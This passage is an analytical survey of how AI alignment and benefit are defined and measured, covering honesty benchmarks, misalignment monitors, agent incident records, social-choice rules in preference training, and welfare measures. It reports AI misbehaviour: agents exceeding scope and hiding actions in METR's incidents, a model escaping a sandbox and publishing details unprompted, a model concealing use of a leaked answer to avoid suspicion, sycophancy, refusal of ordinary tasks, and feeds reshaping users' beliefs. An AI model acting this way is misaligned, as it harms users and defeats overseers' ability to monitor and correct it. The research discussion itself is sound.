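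Claude models rank differently on MASK than on most other measures. Anthropic reports that its most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the same high honesty rate on MASK as the older Opus 4.5 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable models. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse. On benchmarks of obscure facts, however, Mythos Preview came first.

For those benchmarks, the company uses a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so that a model gains nothing by guessing at random among many possible answers. It takes a higher score as a sign of better calibration, meaning that the model is better at declining to answer when it lacks the answer. But like the Brier score, the net score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A model that answers all 100 questions scores 20 if it gets 60 right and 60 if it gets 80 right.

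Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to the idea behind MASK. Anthropic asks a model whether an invented theory exists, and separately asks how people usually apply it. A model that denies the theory exists when asked directly, but then explains its applications, is telling the user what they seem to want to hear, and Anthropic counts this as dishonest. A model that sincerely believes in the theory both times is only wrong. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the models tested.

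MASK's definition is precise, but its main score counts lies, so a model that evades every awkward question can do well. The same model would do badly on the audit if the judge noticed the omissions. Anyone who claims that one model is "more honest" than another therefore needs to specify whether they mean fewer lies, fewer errors or fewer evasions.

### How OpenAI and METR define misalignment

The working definitions that OpenAI and METR use are narrower than the list in Anthropic's audit and differ from each other.

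OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a service that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when mistakes matter, such as when it sends sensitive data or deletes something. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. A flag means only that somebody should review what happened, and OpenAI warns that the monitor misses some problems and flags some legitimate work. If the monitor in OpenAI's Codex simulation is similar, some of the flags for Astra and Sol were false alarms, which is another reason half as many flags needn't mean half as much misbehaviour.

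OpenAI looks for a vaguer kind of misalignment in ordinary chats. Where users' settings allow it, AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for a decline in the user's mood, then consider whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might have caused it. OpenAI uses the decline only to find conversations that deserve a closer look. This is sensible, because mood alone would be a poor measure of alignment when an assistant could keep users cheerful by telling them what they wanted to hear.

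METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores real incidents for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it did. The agents did both in 25 incidents, and in five they took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident, because none of the agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. The collection accompanies METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

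On a plain reading, the three definitions give different answers about the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | Anthropic's audit | OpenAI's monitor | METR's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes fraudulent letters at the user's request | Misaligned | Not misaligned, since it understood the request | Probably not misaligned |
| Stops everyone's evaluations when asked to stop one | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned only if it knew it was going too far |
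| Refuses to help with a tax form | Misaligned | Not misaligned | Not misaligned |
| Praises a terrible business plan | Misaligned | Not misaligned | Not misaligned |

The narrower definitions have advantages. People can usually agree on whether an agent had permission to do something, at least where the permissions are written down, but they may argue at length about whether praise was excessive. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its servers also has little use for a score that includes flattery.

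OpenAI seems to have used a test of this narrow kind when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not stayed within its scope and authorisation well enough, a failing close to what METR calls overreach. A model could fail that test and still do well on most of Anthropic's list, and one that passed could still flatter its users. So the decision doesn't show that GPT-6.1 was worse aligned than its predecessor in every sense.

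The word "knowingly" in METR's definition makes it fairer to agents that misunderstand, but also makes overreach harder to establish. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers, to find out which "motives" led to the misbehaviour and how training produced them. Such an investigation might distinguish an agent that ignored a limit from one that never registered it, which matters because the two could leave identical records of their actions but need completely different fixes.

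Counting incidents is also different from measuring a model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing both misalignment incidents and its models' misalignment properties. An incident shows that a behavior can occur outside a test, which no benchmark can show. But the number of reported incidents depends on how many people use a model and how closely it is monitored. A company that doubled its monitoring might report twice as many incidents from the same model.

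### The criticism of research on "scheming"

Researchers often describe the most serious kind of misalignment as "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. They think both fields relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for.

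In a famous anecdote from ape research, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". One observation couldn't show whether she had invented a name for the swan, as her admirers thought, or had simply noticed some water and then a bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated ones his teachers had just made.

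The system card for Mythos Preview also includes anecdotes. In one, a researcher asked the model to try to get out of a closed computer, and learned that it had succeeded when it emailed him. This shows that the model was able to get out, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do without being asked. The model afterwards published details of the escape, which is better evidence because nobody had suggested it.

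The criticism also applies to some of the language about the model's inner states. Anthropic concludes that earlier versions were "aware their actions were deceptive" partly because internal features associated with concealment and manipulation were active at the time. Such a feature might respond to the subject of concealment as well as to an intention to conceal, in which case it would also be active when the model was reading a detective story. For the training sessions in which the model seemed to be thinking about a grader, Anthropic says it did not test whether those internal states affected the model's behavior.

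Other parts of the assessment are much closer to what Summerfield and colleagues ask for. When the researchers weakened the signals associated with tests, they also altered the network in several unrelated directions as a control, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The unrelated changes had smaller effects, or none that the researchers could distinguish from chance, which rules out the size of the disturbance as the sole explanation, a possibility that an anecdote would have left open.

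A precise definition of "scheming" would also help to classify awkward cases. In one incident, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a question, used it, and understated its confidence in the answer to avoid suspicion. This was covert and arguably strategic, but as far as anyone could tell, the model's goal was to complete the task it had been given, so it is doubtful that it was scheming by the definition above. Researchers could repeat the task and tell the model that it may use the answer. If it then reported the answer openly, it had probably been hiding a broken rule the first time; otherwise, they would have to look for another explanation.

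## Beneficial to whom and by whose values

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". If a system left everyone better off, nobody would need to ask how to weigh its effects on different people. But most choices about AI help some people more than others, and people disagree about which choice is best. Anyone who says one choice is better for humanity is relying on an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences or welfare into one ranking. There are many such rules, and they can produce different rankings for the same people.

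### One hundred people and three policies

Suppose 100 people share a public AI service and must choose one of three policies for it, x, y or z. The table shows how each group ranks the policies and the welfare each member would get under each one, on a scale that allows comparisons between people.

| People | Ranking, best first | Welfare from x | Welfare from y | Welfare from z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
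| 40 | x, y, z | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 35 | z, y, x | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 25 | y, z, x | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Six common rules give these results:

| Rule | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices) | x 40, z 35, y 25 | x |
| Run-off between the top two | z 60, x 40 | z |
| Borda count (2 points for a first place, 1 for a second) | y 125, z 95, x 80 | y |
| Pairwise majority (beats each rival head to head) | y beats x by 60 to 40 and z by 65 to 35 | y |
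| Total welfare | x 400, y 375, z 225 | x |
| Welfare of the worst off | y 3, x 0, z 0 | y |

Every policy wins under at least one rule, and none of the rules is unusual. Britain elects members of parliament by plurality, France elects presidents with a run-off, and cost-benefit analysis is a version of ranking policies by total welfare.

Policy x has the highest total because 40 people get 10 each, while the other 60 get nothing. Policy y gives everyone at least 3. A company that chose x could say it had done the most good for humanity, but it would be odd to say that x benefits all of humanity. The case for x also depends on accurate measurement. If the first group got 9 each from x instead of 10, its total would fall to 360 and y would have the highest total, although nobody's ranking of the policies had changed.

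### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule based on people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete, consistent ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the final ranking does too.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
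- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Plurality fails the third condition. It puts x ahead of z, but if y were withdrawn, y's 25 supporters would switch to z, which would then beat x by 60 to 40 even though nobody had changed their mind about x and z. Pairwise majority fails the first condition. If a third of the people rank the policies x, y, z, another third y, z, x and the rest z, x, y, then a majority prefers x to y, a majority prefers y to z, and a majority prefers z to x.

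The theorem doesn't show that every rule is equally bad, or that a rule will go wrong in every case. Pairwise majority works well for the 100 people above, where it produces the order y, z, x. Arrow's conditions also concern only rules that use nothing but rankings, so the theorem doesn't cover ranking options by total welfare, if we can measure welfare and compare it between people.

### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

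For this reason, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) sets Arrow's theorem aside and uses results from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. These results matter for systems that influence who will exist in the future, such as software that allocates medical resources.

The simplest of these results, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts from principles that most people find attractive. With some invented numbers, it goes like this:

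1. Population A has ten billion people with a welfare of 100. It is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have a welfare of only 3.
2. Population B is a vast number of people at 3. It is better than population C, the same number of people at 2.
3. C is at least as good as population D, in which ten billion people are at 101 and all the others are at 1, because C is equal and nearly everyone in it is better off.
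4. D is at least as good as A, because the original ten billion are better off and the extra lives are worth living.

Together these steps imply that A is better than itself. An AI system whose objective ranks every possible outcome must therefore violate at least one of the principles. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid this if the system still ends up with a complete ranking.

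Eckersley proposes objectives that are sometimes undecided. The system could treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, and he proves that it would have to do so for at least two of the comparisons in such a cycle. Or it could assign a probability to each comparison. In a cycle of n steps, at least one step must then have a chance of 1/n or more of violating a principle, which is 25% in this four-step cycle. The system could then act when one option is clearly more likely to be best and ask a person when none is.

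This is good advice for systems that can wait. A system that has to allocate the last hospital bed can't leave the comparison open, and the person it asks will hold the same inconsistent principles. The results also don't explain the disagreement over x, y and z, which all affect the same 100 people. People disagree there because they have to choose between total welfare and concern for the worst off, each of which gives a consistent answer.

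### The rule hidden in preference training

Developers who train a model on human feedback apply an aggregation rule, whether or not they chose one, because the reward model turns many people's comparisons into a single score for each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affected a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, including who made the comparison. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, which it defines as the average share of comparisons that an answer wins.

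Among the 100 people, y wins 60% of comparisons with x and 65% with z, for an average of 62.5%. The average is 47.5% for z and 40% for x. A developer who trained on these comparisons would therefore get y without deciding to use Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information lowers the welfare of each of 80 richer students by 1 unit, because it wastes their time, and raises the welfare of each of 20 poorer students by 20 units. Including it would raise total welfare by 320 units, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. Giving more weight to strong preferences would fix this case, but it would also give more influence to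 small groups with extreme views.

More data wouldn't help, because comparisons alone don't determine average welfare. If the first group of 40 got 4 from x instead of 10, they would still rank the policies x, y, z and so answer every comparison the same way. But the total for x would fall from 400 to 160, making x the worst policy instead of the best.

The score also depends on which other answers people see. Suppose 55 people rank three answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. Most people rank A first, but A wins only 55% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 72.5% because everyone prefers B to C. If the developer had left out C, A would have won. The 55 could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 45%.

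One way to remove the incentive to lie is random dictatorship, a rule that picks a person at random and follows her preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of such a rule. For the 100 people, it would choose x with a probability of 40%, z with 35% and y, the compromise, with only 25%.

### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

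Borda count at least respects unanimity, ranking a above b whenever everyone prefers a to b. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear rewards, where the model scores an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights. They prove that with such rewards, the standard training method and a broad family of similar ones will violate unanimity for some groups of people. These methods can also reject a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. The same weights have to score all the answers, so the weights that best fit the disputed pairs may put an undisputed pair in the wrong order.

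Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that avoids both failures. It is based on how many head-to-head contests each answer wins, and it never overrides a unanimous preference. Their theorem shows that the failures can occur, but not that they are common. It also assumes fixed features, whereas a real network can adjust its features during training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that produces fewer of these failures than the standard method on both synthetic and real preference data.

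*Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training objectives correspond to different voting rules, so developers could choose a rule openly. They could also try to detect disagreement before averaging the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer, which should be wider where raters disagree. Some raters in their dataset had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Using the bottom of each answer's estimated range instead reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

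The disagreement in this experiment came from two sets of instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about people with different values. Judging an answer by the bottom of its range resembles the rule of protecting the worst off, which a developer would have to defend like any other rule.

### How much average welfare the training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far preference training can fall short of maximizing users' average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

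In their model, each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))).

The number β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

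An example based on their proof shows why. Let β be 5, and suppose 20% of users value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When users compare a with another answer, the minority almost always chooses a, and the majority chooses it about 38% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The data look like coin tosses, so no method can find a, even though its average utility is 0.2 and that of every other answer is 0.08.

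Some methods come closer to this limit than others. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that would win at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted mixture, and its distortion never exceeds the limit. The distortion of standard training is at least about β when β is large, even in the simplest setting. If developers also require the model to stay close to its original behaviour, as they usually do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no upper limit. The reward model fits the pairs that people compare often at the expense of those they compare rarely, and the restricted model may only be able to choose between answers in the rare pairs. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits its leaderboard in the same way, so the top model there needn't be the most useful on average.

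These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare existing chatbots lose. Average utility is also only one possible goal. For example, a method with perfect distortion would give the 100 people policy x and leave 60 of them with nothing.

### Evidence that groups disagree

The choice of rule would rarely matter if people mostly agreed about what is safe or good. Researchers have built two large datasets to study how people's views differ.

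*DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with chatbots, or nearly 1,900 per conversation, because many people answered several questions about each one. Suppose 90 of 100 raters call an answer safe. Developers would typically label it "safe" and treat the other ten ratings as errors. With DICES, researchers can check whether the ten raters who disagreed have anything in common. If nearly all of them belong to one ethnic group, the label hides a disagreement between groups. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes the DICES approach as treating differences of opinion as diversity instead of bias.

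The categories are coarse: two locales, two genders, three age groups and five main ethnic groups. The researchers used statistical models to relate disagreement to demographics, but they say more work is needed on how disagreement should affect decisions about safety.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each described themselves and their values, then talked to several language models and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because every rating links to a profile, researchers can recalculate the results for different groups. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the British and American samples, of 300 people each, match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The remaining 900 or so people come from more than 70 countries, an average of about a dozen from each, which is too few to say what people in any one country want.

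PRISM deliberately concentrates on controversial and value-laden subjects, where it describes disagreement as "rife". It is therefore good evidence that people want different things from an AI system on contested subjects, but it can't show how often they differ over ordinary requests. All the participants spoke English, which probably hides some of the differences.

### What happened when companies asked the public

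*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers selected the rules that had broad support, merged and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on the result. This model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and the two did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

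This shows that public input needn't make a model worse. It is weaker evidence that the model reflects what the public wants, because, as *C3AI* (2025) points out, nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow each principle in their constitutions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment but objects that it is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. Selecting popular statements also tends to leave out divisive subjects, where a developer most needs guidance.

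OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's existing rules, its Model Spec, with people's preferences. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

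An average of 80% could hide a minority who disagreed with the model more often than not. For example, the average would be 80% if nine-tenths of the participants agreed with the model 84% of the time and the rest agreed only 44% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model that did the ranking had learned from data on human preferences. It may therefore have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Model Spec.

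OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some drafted by a reasoning model and others by a researcher. It adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It was cautious partly because participants judged individual answers and weren't asked to consider wider dangers such as mass political persuasion. That is a fair reason, but it left the final decision to the company's own reviewers. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

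### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that developers should look for principles they can justify to everyone affected, rather than for the correct values. They reject two popular targets for alignment, the user's intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives enough guidance when several parties have a stake in what the system does, and neither explains why the people affected should accept the result. For example, if a landlord's chatbot does exactly what the landlord intends, that doesn't give the tenant a reason to accept it.

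They answer that an AI system should follow principles that a fair process has produced. This view belongs to the contractualist tradition in philosophy, which tests principles by asking whether people could agree to them on fair terms. Such principles can vary with the context, and people who disagree about religion or the good life might still accept them. The view also explains what is wrong with the college chatbot. The poorer students have a strong claim to hear about the grant, but the training gave that claim no more weight than the richer students' mild impatience.

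Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. The example of the 100 people shows how hard that can be. The philosopher John Rawls suggested that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone behind the veil has a 40% chance of belonging to the first group, 35% the second and 25% the third. Her expected welfare is 4 from x, 3.75 from y and 2.25 from z. The economist John Harsanyi argued that she should maximise expected welfare, which favours x, while Rawls thought she should guard against the worst outcome, which favours y.

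Other ideas of fairness don't involve a veil. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk based on the work of the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that this can be a reason to make some decisions partly at random. A weighted lottery, for example, would give z a chance too.

Moving the problem may still make it easier. People who will never agree about abortion can often agree on how to count votes, and they can recognise some processes as unfair without a complete definition of fairness. A process is plainly unfair if it excludes tenants from a decision about housing, or if the organisers choose the voting rule after seeing the ballots. Ruling out unfair processes still leaves several acceptable ones that would give different results, and a vote to choose between them would need its own voting rule.

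Existing methods probably fall short even of this looser standard. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) concludes that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions all fail to give a developer enough political legitimacy to settle questions on which reasonable people disagree. In OpenAI's exercise, every participant could read English, the company picked the prompts, and it could reject any proposal. OpenAI lists legitimacy among its concerns and says participants need more context and more time to deliberate.

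## Beneficial by what measure and over what period

In the example of the 100 people, everyone had a welfare score for each policy, such as 10 for policy x. A real developer would have to choose a source for those scores, and that choice can matter as much as the rule for combining them.

### Four measures and two products

The measures can diverge widely, as two invented examples show. Mia has quarrelled with her sister and asks an assistant who was right. It tells her that she was, so she doesn't apologise, and the sisters stop speaking for a year. Dan opens a video app before bed, planning to watch for ten minutes. The feed shows him whatever he is most likely to click, and he watches for two hours, as he does most nights.

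| Measure of benefit | What a tester would record | Flattering assistant | Click-maximising feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied preferences | What people choose | Good: Mia comes back | Good: Dan keeps clicking |
| Reported satisfaction | How people rate it | Good: she gives it five stars | Mixed: he likes each video but regrets the evening |
| Welfare | Health, sleep, friendships, money | Bad: she loses her sister for a year | Probably bad: he is always tired |
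| Interests endorsed on reflection | What people would approve of if they knew the effects | Bad, if she would rather have made up | Depends on what he wants from his evenings |

Developers already collect the data for the first two measures, so using them costs little. But neither measure detects what happened to Mia, and cases like hers may be common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people less willing to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. Participants still rated these answers higher, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who measured benefit by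 ratings would therefore train the model to flatter. The experiments are weaker evidence about welfare, because people's intentions after a conversation don't show how their quarrels ended.

How often people take an AI's advice isn't a much better measure of benefit. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants' wellbeing did not improve.

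Measuring welfare gives the right answer about Mia, but a developer would have to follow her for months and decide how to weigh her good moods against her relationship with her sister. It can also mean overruling people's own judgments. If Dan has a miserable job and the videos are the best part of his day, he may think they are worth two hours of lost sleep. Asking what he would endorse on reflection takes his view into account, and a tester could approximate this by asking him a month later whether he is glad he uses the app. However, a month of using the app may have changed his answer.

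### The case against preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, argues against the first measure. It calls a group of views "preferentist". These views hold that people act, at least approximately, to satisfy their preferences, and that an AI system is aligned if it satisfies those preferences, either one person's or everyone's combined.

One objection is that behaviour is a poor guide to preferences. Developers usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, as in the formula that Gölz and colleagues used, where β measures how reliable the choices are. Suppose sleep is worth 2 to Dan, another video is worth 1, and β is 1. The formula predicts that he will choose sleep about 73% of the time. The probability that he chooses another video 20 times in a row is then about 4 in a trillion, so if he did, a system that learned from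 his behaviour would conclude that he prefers videos. But the formula assumes that his mistakes are independent of each other, which is false if he watches videos out of habit.

A system could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but this is hard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a system that favours simple explanations can't use behaviour alone to rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

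Another objection is that a single number can't represent values that people don't know how to compare. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a judge and becoming a violinist. If she valued the two careers equally, an extra $100 a year as a judge would decide it. It wouldn't, so she doesn't value them equally. People often form a preference only when they have to choose, by working from reasons and values, and a system that records only the choice loses those reasons. The usual theory of rational choice also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, which worried Gabriel too.

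Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected negotiate standards for each system that suit its social role. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. This works well for Mia, since a good assistant would presumably ask what her sister had said. It is less helpful for Dan until people agree on whether a feed should play whatever he picks, like a jukebox, or sometimes recommend something else, as a good librarian might.

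A preferentist could reply that Dan's wish for more sleep is also a preference, and that the system should satisfy his considered preferences instead of following his clicks. This is a good reply to the objection about behaviour, but it requires somebody to judge which preferences count, and Dan's clicks aren't enough to decide that.

Role standards are also limited as a definition of "beneficial" because they measure how a system behaves, and good behaviour can have bad results. To know whether a system leaves people better off, evaluators still have to examine how those people fare.

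### Two benchmarks of flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, by Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark. It has 1,229 questions about seven parts of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 69% of the questions have a fixed right answer, and many of those come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest are requests for advice, and language models playing the part of experts score the responses.

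The benchmark scores a model on each part of life by combining its correct answers, the quality of its advice on that subject, and how well its advice on other subjects takes that part of life into account. It combines scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so one low score pulls the total down sharply. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, scored highest of the 28 models tested, with 72 out of 100. Hilliard and colleagues set 90 as the mark of strong alignment and admit that this figure is somewhat arbitrary.

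The choice of categories affects the total. The model o3 scored only 43 on faith, and without that category its total would be about 78. The other six categories come from the work of Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele, who regarded religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because of research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture. Believers may well want faith included, but a total that depends on it would be of little use to an atheist.

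The health scores also cast doubt on the judges. Llama 3.2 1B, the lowest-scoring model, answered 23% of the factual health questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing, while o3 answered 78% correctly. Yet the judges gave the two models' health advice similar scores, 88 and 92. Perhaps a model can give good advice while knowing hardly any medicine, but the judges may also have rewarded advice for sounding supportive, as Mia did when she gave her assistant five stars.

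*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger effort, built from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. Of its 809 measures, 460 test for good behaviour, such as encouraging a user to see friends, and 349 for bad behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use. For each measure, a language model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model played the user in a six-message conversation with each of ten leading models, for 48,540 conversations in total, and a judge model assessed whether the behaviour had occurred.

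The models showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the bad behaviour in only 53.1%. The simulated user had instructions to provoke a failure, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. In one situation, a student deciding between a design course and a programming course presses the model to choose for her. The model passes if it still invites her to weigh her own interests. The majority view of human experts matched the judge's verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is fairly good agreement, since guessing would have matched it about half the time.

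But the experts checked whether the behaviour occurred, not whether it helped anybody. Some students would probably be better off with a straight answer. Both benchmarks measure whether a model acts in ways experts expect to be good for people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers must eventually connect these behaviours to outcomes in real lives.

Anderson and colleagues want developers to measure such outcomes and train on them. They suggest asking people weeks later whether they have regrets or have made progress towards their goals. This is much harder than asking which of two answers somebody prefers. By the time Mia knows whether she regrets the advice, many other things have happened to her, and it is difficult to tell which sentence of which conversation affected the outcome. Developers therefore tend to train on people's immediate preferences.

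One proposal is an optional mode in which the user chooses whether the model carries out her requests, thinks problems through with her, or challenges her as a coach would. The model would have to explain its disagreements, and she could overrule it. This addresses much of the worry about paternalism, but people who most enjoy hearing that they are right may be the least likely to choose the coach.

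### When the system changes what people want

Waiting for a person's later verdict creates a further problem if the system can influence that verdict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this by adding a variable, θ, to the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. This variable represents the person's state of mind, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. An action may therefore be bad according to her current reward function but good according to the one she would have afterward.

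In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. As he is now, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a believer and rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total from always showing them, judged by Bob as he is at each step, depends on how many steps count:

| Steps counted | Total |
|---|---|
| 1 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 |
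| 3 | 100 |
| 10 | 800 |

A system that maximises this total will convert Bob whenever it looks more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that feeds trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose judgement counts. Seven of them appear here.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
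|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each step | The AI converts Bob if it looks far enough ahead |
| Final reward | The person as he ends up | The AI converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | If Bob already believes, the AI keeps him that way |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The AI shows clickbait |
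| Natural shifts | The person as he would have become without the AI | The AI can't help him grow beyond that, and may still change him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must leave the development of his preferences unchanged | Often the AI can do little or nothing |
| ParetoUD | Every person he could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | Often the AI can do nothing |

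Final reward is appealing because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it also gives a system an incentive to make people easy to please. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can score well by persuading raters that its answer was good, which may partly explain why models flatter.

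Ignoring every later change in a person's preferences isn't safe either. This rule is meant to remove an AI's reason to change people, but it can still lead the AI to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

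ParetoUD avoids such harm by requiring that every version of the person does at least as well with the system as without it. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. For Bob, the only such policy is to do nothing. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but the same rule could stop a tutor from teaching a boy who would rather play, if one of the people he might become would always resent the lessons. People think one influence is legitimate and the other isn't because of what each influence is, but the mathematics doesn't include that information, so the numbers in the two cases could be identical.

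The eighth notion deals with this directly by having someone decide which reward function is correct, so it works only as well as that person's judgement. Carroll and colleagues don't think any of the eight notions is satisfactory in every case. But they observe that people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do so, and AI systems may be able to behave acceptably without one too.

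Changing the horizon doesn't remove the difficulty. Clickbait pleases people now but annoys them later, so a system that looks further ahead will avoid it, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives a system more time to gain reward from changing somebody. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, where a person can change once and never change back, an AI that looks far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the person gives higher average rewards afterwards. A horizon long enough to prevent clickbait may therefore be too long to protect Bob.

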